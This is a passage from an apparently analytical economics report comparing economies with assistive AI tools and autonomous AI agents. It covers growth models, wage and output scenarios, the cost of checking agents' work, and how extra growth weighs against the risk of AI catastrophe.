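| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Fastest possible progress with infinitely productive machines |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Benjamin Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast. However capable it is, AI must take over at least slightly more than half of researchers' tasks to achieve this. If it does 60 percent of the tasks, machines must become roughly 100 times as productive, and if it does 80 percent, 10 times is enough.

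In the earlier example, agents made research effort 11 times as high. With σ at 0.5, they could do that only by taking over at least 55 percent of researchers' tasks. If they could take over only a quarter of the tasks, technology growth would rise from 0.9 percent to at most 3.6 percent a year, instead of 9.9 percent.

The evidence for a σ of 0.5 comes mainly from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, which estimated the equivalent of σ in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The estimate was below one in every field and about 0.5 in the median field. But the study measured how output varies with the people involved, and machines may combine differently. As an example from economics, Jones notes that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take a person a lifetime, yet the understanding of economics has not advanced nearly that much faster. But he expects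 that a superintelligence could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work.

### What double-digit growth would require

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's capabilities are exploding and that this can lead to explosive economic growth in a textbook growth model. They still think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline, but stress that this is not a forecast.

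They suggest thinking about future incomes rather than growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, and one that becomes ten times as large in that time grows by 16.6 percent a year. Few people who predict double-digit growth would say they expect to be ten times as rich in 15 years.

In their view, double-digit growth requires five things to happen together:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
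- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology growth explodes.

Weak links affect the first two conditions. If AI makes some goods very cheap, people may spend the savings on things it can't make, such as scarce land or services they want from a person. Even a fully automated industry then contributes little to growth, because it has become a small part of the economy.

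William Nordhaus found some evidence for this in US spending on 89 categories of consumption from 1929 to 2012. In the 2017 draft of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, he reports that categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. The effect slowed growth in consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology's share, however, rose as its prices fell.

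The requirement that all five conditions hold is too strict. In the Agent World equation, growth can reach 10 percent without any improvement in technology if agents are cheap and productive enough, so explosive growth in technology is not always necessary. The conditions also depend on one another, since AI that could automate most of the economy could probably automate much of research as well. This makes all five more likely to hold together than if they were independent, in which case a 60 percent chance of each would give only an 8 percent chance of all five.

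Moll and Imas have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. Winning would be little evidence for their baseline, since they would also win if growth were 12 percent.

Moll and Imas's baseline is close to the median growth rate in Agent World, which is 4.6 percent. Sytsma's model produces that rate with perfect substitutes, no friction and, in many runs, a shortage of agents, whereas Moll and Imas expect abundant capabilities that the economy is slow to use. They would therefore disagree about what could raise growth. More computing hardware would help in Sytsma's model, but it would do little about customers who want a human nurse.

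### Looking for signs of an explosion

Economic statistics might show early signs of explosive growth. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, developed tests for such signs, defining a singularity as growth of more than 20 percent a year. He argues that growth becomes unbounded only if information capital, such as computers and software, can easily replace other inputs in production, with an elasticity of substitution above one. Capital then takes a growing share of income, and growth accelerates because the economy can produce capital. In one simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10 percent a year, growth takes off after about 70 years.

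The 2017 draft reports these results for the United States:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous, close to one |
| Rising productivity growth | No |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Yes, but on trend it reaches 80% only around 2100 |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Yes, but on trend it is over a century from dominating |
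| Fast productivity growth that statistics miss | No |

Nordhaus chose 80 percent for capital's share because growth in his simulation passes 20 percent a year at about that point. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

The data end around 2015, so the tests can't show any effect of recent AI. Extending a past trend in a straight line is also a poor way to date something that is assumed to speed up. A deeper problem is that in Jones and Tonetti's model, growth can explode even though σ is only 0.3, because machines keep taking over tasks. Capital's share of income can stay at about 37 percent as this happens, because automation raises it and cheaper machines lower it. An economy could therefore fail Nordhaus's first and third tests and still be heading for an explosion. The speed at which machines take over human tasks would be a better warning sign, but official statistics don't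 measure it.

### How σ and the share of tasks change the growth gap

The same formulas give a rough upper limit on what agents could add in production. Suppose that over 20 years agents take over a share m of the work people now do, that their labour is free and unlimited, and that ordinary capital keeps pace with output. If people move to the remaining work, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−m))^(1/(1−σ)). If they can't move, the exponent is σ/(1−σ). The table shows these gains in percentage points of growth a year.

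| Share of people's work that agents take over | σ = 0.3, people can't move | σ = 0.3, people move | σ = 0.5, people can't move | σ = 0.5, people move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| 80% | 3.5 | 12.2 | 8.4 | 17.5 |

Tools add only about 0.2 points to growth in Tool World, so these figures are close to the growth gap that agents could produce without doing any research. Whether people can change jobs matters at least as much as whether σ is 0.3 or 0.5. To match Agent World's average growth of 5.8 percent with σ at 0.3, agents would have to take over 42 percent of people's work if everyone could change jobs freely, and 83 percent if nobody could.

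The same gain in output produces faster annual growth if it arrives sooner. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the GATE model can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. With σ at 0.3, automating 30 percent of people's work raises output by at most 66 percent in the formula above. That maximum gain amounts to 2.6 percent a year over 20 years, but 20 percent a year if it happens in less than three. Epoch AI finds the near-term predictions of GATE's default settings implausible. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, including production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules it out. The table supports that conclusion when AI automates a large share of work, but not when it automates a small share.

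These are all level effects. Once agents stop taking over new tasks, growth falls back to a rate that depends on the people doing the remaining ones. To keep adding to growth, machines have to take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks every year, which adds x/(1−σ). With σ at 0.3, the 1.7 percent a year that ChatGPT estimated for private business adds 2.4 percentage points, and the computer industry's 4.2 percent adds 6.0. If agents raised the whole economy from the first rate to the second, growth would be 3.6 points faster, close to Sytsma's average growth gap of 3.8. After 20 years at the higher rate, people would still be doing about 8 percent of all tasks, compared with 19 percent in 2023.

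## Economies where AI assists with some tasks and performs others

Real economies will mix tools and agents. A hospital may use AI to help its doctors write notes while an agent handles the billing on its own. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) places a case like this between a tools-only economy and full automation. In this case, AI does some essential tasks and people move to the others, where their labor is scarce and well paid. Output rises much further than with tools alone, but human labor still eventually limits it.

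### A model in which autonomy can vary

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, models the United States economy to 2030 with the degree of AI autonomy as an explicit input. It divides work into tasks, such as reviewing a contract, and each task into many instances. In the model, AI can affect only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 percent of workers.

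AI can augment an instance of work, for example by helping a lawyer review a contract faster, or automate it. If a machine does the whole review, the money that paid for the lawyer's time pays for capital instead. Some automation also creates new tasks for people. The elasticity of substitution between instances is 0.5, so the work that AI doesn't improve limits total output.

The scenarios differ in how capable AI is, how widely firms use it, how much it helps, and how much of its work it does alone.

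| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that is automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP relative to no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
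| GDP growth over the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage relative to no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations relative to no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, GDP would grow by 2 percent a year, labour would receive 60 percent of income and unemployment would be 3.8 percent. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would be without AI, so nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Workers outside the cognitive occupations become relatively scarce, so their wages rise by 34 percent.

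Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers imply GDP 8.6 percent higher in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. Respondents expect AI to be more capable than in that scenario but to do only about half of its work alone. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, about 10 percent of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario.

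### How much of the difference comes from autonomy

To a first approximation, total factor productivity rises by the same product of four numbers as in Acemoglu's estimate. For the substantial scenario, with the 57 percent gain written as its logarithm, 0.45, that is

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent.

This formula does not include autonomy, so if AI makes a contract review 30 percent cheaper, productivity rises by the same amount whether or not a lawyer is still involved. Autonomy raises output separately, because when a machine takes over the review, the lawyer can do other work and investment in machines increases.

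The paper's scenarios differ in several inputs at once, but its equations allow each input to be changed separately. The next table shows how each change affects GDP in 2030, relative to an economy without AI. It combines the automation share and the number of new tasks into one input, autonomy. It also assumes that displaced workers find other jobs immediately and leaves out the small effect on research, so the extreme scenario gives 43 percent instead of 32.

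| Input changed | Modest scenario, with this input at its extreme value | Extreme scenario, with this input at its modest value |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.6% | +43% |
| Adoption | +4.9% | +12% |
| Capability | +4.1% | +14% |
| Autonomy | +3.5% | +24% |
| Gain where AI is used | +2.7% | +31% |

Autonomy ranks third in both columns. It roughly doubles the effect of AI in either scenario, whereas the other three inputs together raise that effect about fifteenfold. An economy gains little from highly autonomous AI if few firms use it.

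In this model, AI can bring very fast growth even if it only assists people and automates nothing. In the extreme scenario, GDP would then be 21 percent higher in 2030, and growth in the final year would be 11.6 percent, compared with 19.3 percent when AI does 90 percent of its work alone. This gap in growth comes from AI spreading very quickly through the economy and would shrink once the spread slowed.

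This comparison assumes that a tool raises productivity as much as an agent does, by 123 percent. This assumption favors tools, since a person who has to take part in every task may limit the gain. If the gain from tools stayed at the modest scenario's 35 percent, which is closer to what field trials have found, GDP would be 8 percent higher instead of 21 percent.

### How capital supply changes the value of autonomy

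Automated work needs capital, so autonomy raises GDP more when the economy can add capital easily. Korinek and colleagues measure how easily it can do so with the elasticity of capital supply, the percentage by which the capital stock grows when the return on it (before depreciation) rises by 1 percent. They set it at 3. If it is 1 instead, GDP in their extreme scenario is 21 percent higher than without AI, and the average wage falls by 9 percent. With unlimited capital at an unchanged return, GDP is 43 percent higher than without AI, and the average wage rises by 30 percent.

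Under the same simplifying assumptions as before, the advantage of agents over tools in the extreme scenario varies even more:

| Elasticity of capital supply | GDP if AI only assists | GDP if AI does 90% of its work alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +18% | +29% | 10 points |
| 3 | +21% | +43% | 22 points |
| Unlimited | +23% | +58% | 35 points |

The amount of capital in the extreme scenario is hard to believe. By 2030 the published version has 56 percent more capital than an economy without AI. The model's ordinary capital stock is worth about three and a half years of output, so the addition is worth nearly two years of output. Brown's (2026) chart in *How AI might reshape the economy* shows GDP without AI at $33.6 trillion in January 2030, so the extra capital is worth about $66 trillion. Building it in three and a half years would take more than half of national output each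 year, on top of normal investment. Even with an elasticity of 1, building the extra capital would take about a third of output each year.

Korinek and colleagues chose a high elasticity because computing hardware is quick to build and investors around the world can pay for it. Agents might also need less capital than the model assumes. In the extreme scenario, an automated task costs about 45 percent as much as paying a person to do it, but agents could be far cheaper, based on the earlier estimates of hardware costs.

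### A small role for research

Research contributes very little in any of the three scenarios. The economy spends a fixed share of GDP on research, so AI increases research only by making the economy larger. In the extreme scenario, research spending in 2030 is about a third higher than without AI. If it stayed that much higher, the stock of ideas would eventually be 10 percent larger, but by 2030 it is only 0.6 percent larger.

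In the model, unlike in Agent World, AI agents do not join the research workforce and new ideas do not improve AI. Korinek and colleagues therefore call their research effect a likely lower bound. The model also omits the possibility that unemployment reduces consumer spending, an omission that Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) stresses. The extreme scenario could therefore understate the effect of research and overstate demand.

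Data on how people use AI give some idea of the present automation share. In 2025, Anthropic found that about half of the use of its Claude app was automation, in which a user delegates a task and the model carries it out. Among businesses that build its models into their own software, the figure was 77 percent. These are shares of AI use, so they are a poor measure of how much of a job the AI does. Delegating an email counts as automation even if the person then rewrites it.

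### Tools and agents inside firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) compares an economy where AI can only advise people with one where it can also work independently. The AI knows the same amount in both, so any difference in outcomes comes from its autonomy.

In their model, a person's knowledge is the share of work problems they can solve, from 0 to 1. Someone who solves a problem produces one unit of output. Someone who can't may ask a more knowledgeable person, a "solver", for help, which takes part of the solver's time. Firms therefore give routine work to less knowledgeable people and leave the problems those people can't solve to experts. If each question takes half a unit of a solver's time, one solver can support two workers who know nothing, or four who can solve half of their problems.

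In Ide and Talamàs's model, each AI agent uses one unit of computing power and has the same knowledge as a person at a given level. Autonomous AI can do routine work, advise others, or produce on its own, while non-autonomous AI can only advise. The model assumes that there is more computing power than people can use, and the two economies differ most in what happens to the surplus. Autonomous agents use it to produce on their own. In the non-autonomous economy it goes unused because there is nobody left to advise, so the price of computing power falls to zero.

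The table shows one of their examples, in which AI can solve 85 percent of problems and people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the added assumption of enough computing power for three agents per person.

| | No AI | AI that only advises | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Wage of a person who knows as much as the AI | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
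| Wage of the most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |
| Average wage | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Income from computing power, per person | 0 | 0 | 2.55 |
| Total output per person | 0.69 | 0.87 | 3.26 |

The least knowledgeable people do best with AI that only advises, because it gives them free expert help and doesn't compete for their jobs. The most knowledgeable do best with autonomous AI, because it takes over routine work and brings them only the problems it can't solve. With AI that only advises, they lose income in this example because the AI competes with them as an adviser.

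Ide and Talamàs prove that output is always higher with autonomous AI than with AI that only advises. In the example it is nearly four times as high, but this ratio depends directly on the assumed number of agents. The whole gain goes to the owners of computing power. People as a group earn 22 percent more from their work when AI only advises.

The two cases may explain why studies of AI at work seem to conflict. Experiments with AI assistants often find that beginners gain most, while job advertisements show that firms sought fewer people for entry-level office work after ChatGPT's release. Ide and Talamàs suggest that the experiments test AI as an adviser, whereas firms hiring fewer beginners already treat it as a basic worker.

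The model describes the level of output rather than its growth, since computing power is fixed and there is no investment or research. But it implies that with autonomous AI, an economy could keep growing by building more hardware, because each additional unit of computing power adds 0.85 units of output. With AI that only advises, more hardware adds nothing once everyone has all the advice they can use. This is a simple version of the difference between Tool World and Agent World, although the model assumes that there is always more work for another agent to do.

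### The cost of checking AI's work

An agent that needs a person to approve everything it does is in some ways still a tool. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the scarce input in an economy with many agents will be people's capacity to verify the agents' work. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. The amount of work agents can do therefore grows faster than the amount people can afford to check.

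Suppose checking a task takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do it. If people spend all their time checking, output can rise at most tenfold, however many agents there are. Agents then have only a level effect, like tools that stop improving. For output per person to keep growing by 10 percent a year, checking time per unit of output would have to halve about every seven years.

Checking also makes automation less profitable. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, automation lowers the cost of a task by 55 percent. If a person then spent a fifth of the original time checking the result, the saving would fall to 35 percent.

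Catalini and colleagues use this idea to explain why people first used AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, where they can judge the results in seconds. The difficult cases are tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A firm may still use agents for them because it keeps the savings while other people bear part of the cost of mistakes. Measured output could then rise even though some of it is worthless or harmful, so a gap in GDP growth would overstate the real gain.

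The number of people who can check the agents' work may also shrink. Junior staff become experts partly by doing routine work, so a law firm that gives all its document review to agents today may have fewer lawyers who can check that review in ten years.

Catalini and colleagues write that society's capacity to verify strictly caps the value agents can create. This is too strong as a general rule. A computer can check a formal proof or test whether a program runs faster, and a factory doesn't inspect every screw. Where mistakes do little harm, checking a small sample may be enough.

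Using one AI to check another is cheaper still, but Catalini and colleagues warn that both may miss the same errors. If an agent gets 10 percent of its tasks wrong and an independent checker misses a tenth of the errors, 1 percent of the results are still wrong. If the checker misses half of the errors because it was trained in the same way, 5 percent are wrong. Agents will probably act most like tools where mistakes are serious and no independent automatic check exists, such as in medicine or law.

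### Whether a tools-only economy could last

Some people hope to avoid the dangers of autonomous AI by building only systems that give information and leave every action to people. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that such tools would be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents. An agent doesn't have to wait for someone to approve each step, and it can learn from the results of its own actions. A firm that requires a person to approve its AI's actions would therefore tend to lose customers to one that doesn't.

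Ide and Talamàs's model supports the economic part of this argument. When AI can only advise, spare computing power earns nothing. In the example, the owner of an idle unit could earn 0.85 by letting it work autonomously, so the pressure to turn tools into agents grows with the amount of spare hardware. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, likewise says that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

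Gwern's claim that agents will be more intelligent than tools is less certain, because much of what a language model knows comes from learning to predict a fixed collection of text, which involves no action in the world. Gwern's economic argument doesn't depend on that claim, since an agent that is no smarter than a tool can still save a person's time. But it applies only where the value of the time saved exceeds the harm from mistakes that a person would have caught. The cost of checking for mistakes could therefore keep tools in use for many jobs even without regulation, while agents take over others.

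In his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues for staying with tools. He says that tools could deliver most of what people want from AI, including medical advances, and that nobody yet knows how to control a general system that outperforms people. He doesn't expect companies to hold back voluntarily, so he wants governments to set binding safety standards, as they do for medicines and aircraft, and to allow only systems that their makers can show are under control. He thinks the United States and China would each do this out of self-interest, since neither gains from building something it can't control.

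Tegmark defines a tool by whether people can control it and whether it serves a specific purpose. His definition is broader than this report's definition of an assistive tool. A system that reads X-rays without a doctor could meet his definition, although it would count as automation in Korinek and colleagues' model. An economy that followed his proposal could therefore automate many separate tasks and grow faster than Tool World. It would do without general agents that can move between jobs, and it would have to develop and approve a system for each kind of work.

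Gwern and Tegmark agree more than they first seem to. If Gwern is right about the incentives, a tools-only economy can last only if someone enforces it, and Tegmark proposes enforcing it. Enforcement would be difficult because the same language model can be a tool or an agent depending on the software around it. A short program that feeds the model's answers back to it and carries out its instructions may be enough to turn a tool into an agent. Regulators would find it easier to monitor large data centres than to monitor how people use a model.

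Countries would also face this competition. At the median growth rates in Sytsma's simulations, an economy with agents would become twice as large as an initially equal economy with tools after about 27 years. A government could accept that for a while, but if the gap in growth rates were 8 percentage points, as in the calculation for 2030, the same divergence would take about nine years.

Support for such a policy at home might depend on who owns the computing power. In the example from Ide and Talamàs's model, about 87 percent of people earn higher wages when AI only advises than when it is autonomous. But if everyone owned an equal share of the computing power, even the least knowledgeable person would have an income of 2.98 with autonomous AI, compared with 0.85 with AI that only advises.

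## What the extra growth is worth against the risk

Sytsma's simulations leave out any chance that agents cause a catastrophe. Economists have estimated how much this omission matters by asking either how large a benefit outside the model, such as greater safety, would make tools as attractive as agents, or how large a chance of catastrophe would cancel the gains from growth.

### The price of giving up agents

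Sytsma takes the first approach. For each run, Sytsma adds up output to 2045 in each world and discounts it at 8 percent a year, so a dollar of output in 2045 counts for 21 cents today.

These totals vary widely between runs, so Sytsma reduces them to a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed total that a planner would accept in place of a random draw. The certainty equivalent depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ (gamma), which measures how quickly the value of extra income falls as income rises. When income doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by half if γ is 1 and by three quarters if γ is 2. A planner with an even chance of getting 12 or 24 would accept a guaranteed 17 instead if γ is 1, and as little as 13 if γ is 10.

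| γ | Boost that Tool World needs to match Agent World, in multiples of 2025 output | The same boost in percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 23% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 21% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 18% |
| 5 | 1.7 | 14% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 10% |

The planner should choose tools if doing without agents brings other benefits worth more than the sum in the middle column. That sum falls as γ rises because a more cautious planner gives less weight to the few runs with enormous growth. No run contains a catastrophe, so the fall does not reflect fear of one.

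The printed formula scales Agent World's output, although the text describes a boost to Tool World. Its result is negative because it gives the cut that would bring Agent World down to Tool World's level. A 23 percent boost to Tool World is equivalent to a 19 percent cut to Agent World, and the gap in dollars is the same. If the 23 percent were instead a cut to Agent World, the gap would be worth 3.6 times 2025 output rather than 2.8. The table's dollar values fit a boost to Tool World, because they imply a discounted total of about 12 times 2025 output, which is what 20 years of 2 percent growth would give.

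These sums look small next to Agent World's output in 2045, which is on average 3.55 times Tool World's. This is because a few extreme runs account for much of that ratio, and because the gap opens late in a typical run. In an earlier example, Agent World grew by 2 percent a year for ten years and then by 7.2 percent a year for the next ten, ending up 1.65 times as large as Tool World. Its extra output over the 20 years adds up to 4.6 times 2025 output, or 1.2 times after discounting. If it had reached the same size through steady growth of 4.6 percent a year, the discounted gain would have been 3.0 times 2025 output.

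The gain also depends on the discount rate. At 4 percent instead of 8, the gain in the example with late growth would be 2.4 times 2025 output.

Stopping in 2045 also leaves out later gains. When Sytsma lets the growth gap continue forever, the required sum rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times 2025 output. The total is finite only if growth stays below the discount rate. If the example economy kept growing by 7.2 percent, its output after 2045 would be worth about 70 times 2025 output, so Sytsma's range presumably assumes slower growth.

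The value governments place on a life can be used to convert money roughly into risk. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US agencies value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person, about $85,000. By this measure, 1.2 to 2.8 times annual output is worth the same as avoiding a 1.0 to 2.4 percent chance that everyone dies. The sums that include growth after 2045 correspond to a 2.0 to 6.5 percent chance.

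If agents add more risk than that, tools are the better choice even for people who care only about those alive today. The conversion assumes that the catastrophe happens immediately. If it happened ten years later, discounting at 8 percent would roughly double the acceptable risks.

### What a delay costs

Sytsma also estimates the value of bringing the takeoff forward by one year. At an 8 percent discount rate, the median estimate is 60 percent of 2025 output, and the middle 90 percent of runs range from 20 to 380 percent.

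The formula moves the whole economy one year ahead along its growth path, so it also counts growth that would have happened without agents. For an economy that grew by 2 percent a year and had no agents, it would give about 20 percent, the same as the bottom of that range. For the example with late growth, it gives about 50 percent, but the loss from delaying the agents' contribution by a year would be only 26 percent.

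Even that probably overstates the effect of the takeoff year in Sytsma's model. If η is 0.5, delaying takeoff from 2027 to 2028 reduces the number of agents per unit of hardware by 15 percent for one year and makes no difference to χ after that. Running the simulation twice, with takeoff one year apart, would measure the effect directly.

Sytsma divides the median by 12 to get a cost of 5 percent of output per month of delay. At that rate, a 24-month delay would cost 1.2 times 2025 output, the lowest sum in the table above. Sytsma infers that safety measures causing a longer delay would exceed the threshold for choosing tools.

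This would make a two-year delay as costly as having no agents before 2045. That can't be right, because an economy that waits two years still has agents afterwards. The inference also combines a median with the certainty equivalent of the most cautious planner. For the least cautious planner, the same arithmetic gives 56 months. In the example, a two-year delay costs about half of 2025 output, or 40 percent of what agents add by 2045.

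It makes sense to judge a delay by whether it reduces the risk enough to justify the lost output. If a life is worth $10 million, giving up half a year's output is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by about 0.4 percentage points.

Whether a delay can do that depends on how people use the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and building stronger models. If the company stops building stronger models but does no safety research, its existing models remain just as dangerous, and it is no better prepared for the next ones.

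In Gan's main scenario, which uses a forecasting group's judgments, development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the company instead puts all its computing into safety research first, then resumes development while still using spare computing for safety, the risk falls to 8 percent and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. But nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides, so the result only illustrates the trade-off.

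### Growth against a chance of extinction

The second approach starts from the risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones asks how long people should use an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone for each year of use.

Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption. A 1 percent risk of losing that year is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent that the AI adds. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain. How soon that happens depends on γ.

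| γ | Years of use | Consumption at the end, relative to today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the cost is 12 percent of consumption from the start, and people should not use the AI in any of these cases.

The results differ so much because well-being has an upper limit when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, Jones's measure of well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. It is 6 today and can't exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would raise it by only a sixth. Someone whose consumption would otherwise stay at today's level should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death to get it. With γ at 1, well-being has no upper limit, so a large enough gain can justify almost any risk.

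In Jones's second model, people face a one-time risk of extinction when they adopt AI, and the alternative is ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. The first column of results comes from applying Jones's formula to the median growth rate in Agent World, assuming that rate lasts forever.

| γ | Growth of 4.6% | Growth of 10% | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the mortality rate |
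|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 15% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, Agent World's growth justifies a risk of 1 to 3 percent, close to the range from Sytsma's calculations. At these values of γ, the size of the growth gap matters little. Going from 4.6 percent growth to infinite consumption less than triples the acceptable risk, whereas lowering γ from 2 to about 1 raises it fivefold at 4.6 percent growth.

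A small growth gap justifies very little risk. If weak links held growth to 3 percent and γ were 2, the highest acceptable risk would be 1.5 percent. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* argues that weak links may also make the dangers arrive sooner, because damaging one essential part of a system, such as its financial network, can do great harm. AI could then become dangerous well before it made people much richer.

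Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than higher incomes do. In the last column, AI halves the mortality rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra years of life don't lose their value as people get richer, so even someone with γ at 3 should accept a risk of about one in four. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares the choice to that of a patient considering dangerous surgery that could add many healthy years. The patient may also gain by waiting for a more skilful surgeon.

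For the choice between agents and tools, however, only the extra reduction in mortality from agents counts. If AI tools could bring the same medical advances, the acceptable risk would fall back to a few percent.

Jones's 2025 paper cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. With γ at 2 or 3, either risk is too high to accept for 10 percent growth alone, but acceptable if AI also halves mortality. These estimates cover AI in general, so some of the risk might remain in an economy that used only assistive AI tools.

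Jones also assumes that everyone shares the growth equally. In several of the models above, most of the gains go to hardware owners. People who live on their wages would then face the same risk for little or no benefit, unless governments redistributed the gains.

In the model, a 10 percent chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. Giving more weight to the future also lowers it, unless AI reduces mortality. In that case the acceptable risk can exceed 90 percent, partly because the model keeps the birth rate fixed, so longer lives mean a permanently faster-growing population. If the number of births each year were fixed instead, doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of at most 50 percent.

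### Adopting agents while learning about the risk

Jones assumes the risk is known. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology when nobody yet knows whether it will prove disastrous. In their model, some industries that use the technology can't go back to the old one if a disaster happens. Each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe, so the best policy is to start with the industries where it could do the least harm and add others as confidence grows.

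In their example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of eventually causing a disaster, which would take an average of 20 years to arrive. Half of the industries using the technology could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance of one still to come falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent.

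Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, but almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent. Faster growth justifies slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay matters less. If the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, however, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

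The example probably overstates how long an economy should wait for agents. It assumes the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one, so waiting sacrifices little output at first. By the paper's formula, even the safest industries should wait about 18 years in the slower case and 9 in the faster one. Waiting would sacrifice more output if agents were already more productive than the alternatives. The model also requires growth below its 4 percent discount rate, which rules out Agent World's median growth of 4.6 percent.

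Waiting helps in this model because people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not they use the technology. If some dangers become visible only when many agents are at work, people would learn nothing about them under a complete ban. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They find that the policy with the best worst-case result limits how fast companies can scale up the technology, with the regulator adjusting the limit as evidence arrives.

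In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies would adopt a new technology too quickly without regulation because they bear only part of the damage from a disaster. A tax on use can slow them down, but a single rate for every industry can't change which ones adopt first. If the industries that could do the most harm to others have the least to lose themselves, they adopt first. In that case, it is better for the regulator to bar them from using the technology until it has a longer safety record.
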